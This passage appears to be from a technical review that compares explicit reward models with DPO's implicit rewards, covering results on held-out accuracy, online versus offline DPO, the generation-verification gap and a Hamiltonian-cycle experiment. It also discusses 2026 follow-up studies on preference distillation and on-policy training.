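Explicit reward models are more accurate than implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but most of the gap is already present on the original test set. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. These results support a weaker claim than Razin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The team explains the gap on the original test set by arguing that new responses to new prompts are themselves a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens.

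A second experiment gives stronger support. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions, explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same set. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which have a different form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

Implicit models did as well as separate models or better when tested on a subject they were not trained on. After training on chat, they led on RewardBench mathematics and code, and after training on mathematics, they scored 74.0% on code against 60.4% for separate models. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. It may have little to do with the preference data, as implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, 22 points more than those trained on mathematics. A good score there may reflect the probabilities that the starting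 language model already assigned to the responses.

Several other possible explanations did not account for the gap. It remained when the team removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, averaged the representations of all tokens in the explicit model instead of using only the last, or changed the learning rate or β. Reward models that answer Yes or No when asked whether a response is good behaved much like the explicit ones, scoring 71.4% on the original test set. The explicit models' scores were also more widely spread relative to their standard deviation, which should speed up policy training.

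### Summaries from the same preference pairs

Better accuracy on held-out pairs does not necessarily give a better policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues compared the policies in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained Pythia models, already tuned on example summaries, to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged each summary against one written by a person.

Offline DPO trained on about 93,000 preference pairs. For online DPO, the team first fitted an explicit reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same supervised model. A policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. DPO trained on the best summary as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The policy generated its summaries only once, before this DPO training began.

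| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised start | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the supervised model took as many gradient steps as one pass of DPO, and online DPO starting from the DPO model took the same total number of steps as two passes. All the runs used the same loss and settings. Because that loss depends only on which summary ranked higher, a wider spread of reward scores cannot explain the gain.

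The result is puzzling because the reward model learned only from pairs that DPO also had, and processing data cannot add information to it (the data processing inequality). Swamy and colleagues use this principle to argue that fresh samples are not valuable in themselves, since their labels come from a model trained on the old pairs.

They also test or argue against three other explanations. One is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference, but adding a KL penalty to it did not close the gap in earlier studies, and here both methods used the same form of regularisation. Another is that extra samples make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised online DPO's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The third is that reward models gain more than policies do from varied data. They tested this by replacing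 the human comparisons with pairs written entirely by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They grant that these factors may contribute.

The one explanation not ruled out was that explicit reward models generalise better. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average likelihood of held-out comparisons was 0.593 with an explicit reward, 0.567 with an implicit reward that left out the reference policy, and 0.526 with DPO's reward. This ranking matches the one Razin and colleagues found, but the comparison is less well controlled, because the explicit models trained with a learning rate ten times as high as the implicit ones, and the two implicit versions used different values of β, which directly changes the likelihood.

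The experiment is not a strict test of the equivalence theorems either. In the theorems, the second stage maximises a KL-penalised reward, whereas in the experiment it trains on the best and worst of 25 samples. The labels on these pairs never contradict the reward model, so the loss always favours a wider margin, and how far the policy moves depends heavily on when training stops.

### Is checking an answer simpler than writing one?

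Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of a separate reward model to a generation-verification gap, which means that judging a response is often simpler than producing a good one. The gap can arise because a policy must account for every possible continuation when it picks each token. The three-response example has no such gap, because turning rewards into a policy takes only an exponential and a division.

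Large neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. A fitted reward model should therefore be fairly simple, and reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for it. The two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF with an entropy term gives the same result as maximum likelihood over that smaller set of policies, provided the policy class contains the set.

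Three experiments support them to different degrees. In the first, reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, while larger policies wrote better summaries. A small network is evidently enough for this reward. The experiment is weaker evidence that the policy needs a larger network, because larger language models write better summaries even before preference training.

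Next, they shortened the task to two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the last experiment, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Judging well requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so judging is no simpler than writing. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

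The ROUGE-L result fits the account by Razin and colleagues just as well, because a model that attends too closely to exact words is not at a disadvantage when the reward depends on them. The two-word result is harder for them to explain, because their theorem about unseen tokens predicts the largest advantage for explicit models on very short responses. However, the theorem concerns words absent from the training data, and many of the words in the two-word summaries may have appeared there.

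Razin and colleagues dispute one step of the generation-verification argument, which is that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses before it can recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its policy is at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as the reference policy to produce a correct response. With δ = 3 and β = 1, that factor is about 20. If the reference policy solved a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy might solve it only once in 50 billion, even though its implicit reward ranked every correct response above every incorrect one.

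Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP. They trained Pythia models of about 1 billion parameters on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%. When asked to generate a route, the implicit models never produced a valid one, even for graphs in the training set.

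The failure to generate is not very striking, because each model made only one attempt per graph and a random ordering of ten vertices matches a given cycle about once in 181,440 tries. Even a model ten times better than random guessing could easily have produced no correct cycles. The accuracy result is more important, because the task has a large generation-verification gap and the implicit models were still no less accurate than the separate ones.

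The two groups therefore disagree about why implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out pairs. Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of learning something equivalent to a generator. The Hamiltonian experiment is a counterexample to that as a general rule, but implicit rewards may still often need more data when the policy is complicated. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not how many comparisons training needs to find it, and the experiment covers only one small artificial task.

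The two groups' accounts of the policies are compatible. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO, and they suggest reliance on surface wording as another cause. Both groups also agree that explicit models are usually more accurate on data like the training set. Neither group tested whether reinforcement learning against a verifier would teach the Pythia models to find Hamiltonian cycles.

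Further training on the implicit reward with the same β could not have corrected the policy, because the policy that already fails is the KL-penalised optimum for that reward. An explicit reward with the same small margin δ would multiply the odds of a correct route by only exp(δ/β). A separate reward model lets developers lower β without refitting the reward, but a policy that never samples a valid route would still receive no useful signal.

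### Comparisons published in 2026

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) repeated the comparison on HH-RLHF with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. It used a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the true reward, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results. Unlike the summarisation study, it kept the same learning rate and batch size throughout. Three rounds of DPO on the policy's own samples, labelled by an explicit reward model, beat offline DPO at both sizes. The explicit model's predicted preferences were also closer to the true probabilities, and it judged newly generated responses more accurately.

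They then removed the sampling and kept the explicit model. Their method, DP3O, fits this model to the pairs, then trains the policy to match a mix of the model's predicted probabilities and the original labels on those same pairs. This is close to the preference distillation of *Beyond RLHF*. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%. If that holds more widely, much of the gain comes from replacing single human labels with the explicit model's smoother predictions, and less from sampling.

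In the summarisation study, Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss throughout, partly because they saw no clear way to use a reward model offline. One way is distillation, which pulls the policy towards the optimum for the fitted reward, at least on the responses in the data.

Sampling new responses has a separate benefit when people label them, because those labels do add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* lists eight studies in which on-policy preference training beat offline training. It also proves that, in the worst case, a learner that sees only samples from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to C/ε², where C measures how poorly those samples cover the target and ε is the permitted error. The overhead for on-policy training is exponentially smaller.

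*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) compared DPO with on-policy reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF prompts and found that the better method depended on the starting point. DPO treated GPT-5.1's answers as chosen and the policy's own answers as rejected. Reinforcement learning maximised the average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from Gemma 3 27B. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each result with the original model, and the win rates exclude ties.

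| Starting point | DPO | On-policy RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after imitating the GPT-5.1 answers | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after imitating the GPT-5.1 answers | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Imitation alone gave 79.0% for Qwen and 50.1% for Gemma, so DPO added 3 or 4 points in each case. On-policy training lowered Qwen's score by 5 points and raised Gemma's by 26. DPO probably did badly when it started from the original Qwen model because the chosen answers came from a much stronger model and were unlike anything the policy would write. In this situation, Rafailov and colleagues recommend imitating the chosen responses first.

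These figures do not isolate the effect of a separate reward model, because the reward came from another language model's ratings, which were not available to DPO. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes a similar problem in its own tests against DPO, where the two methods have different information because only one uses a reward model. A method built on a reward model is most fairly compared with PPO using the same reward model, the same prompts and the same amount of generated text.

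*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also reports drawbacks of DPO compared with PPO on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, but notes that DPO needs less memory because training keeps only the policy loaded. The experiments with Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 that compare offline DPO with on-policy training all train policies of at most 4 billion parameters, and the newest of these model families dates from 2025. They are weak evidence about which method would work better on the much larger models that companies now deploy.
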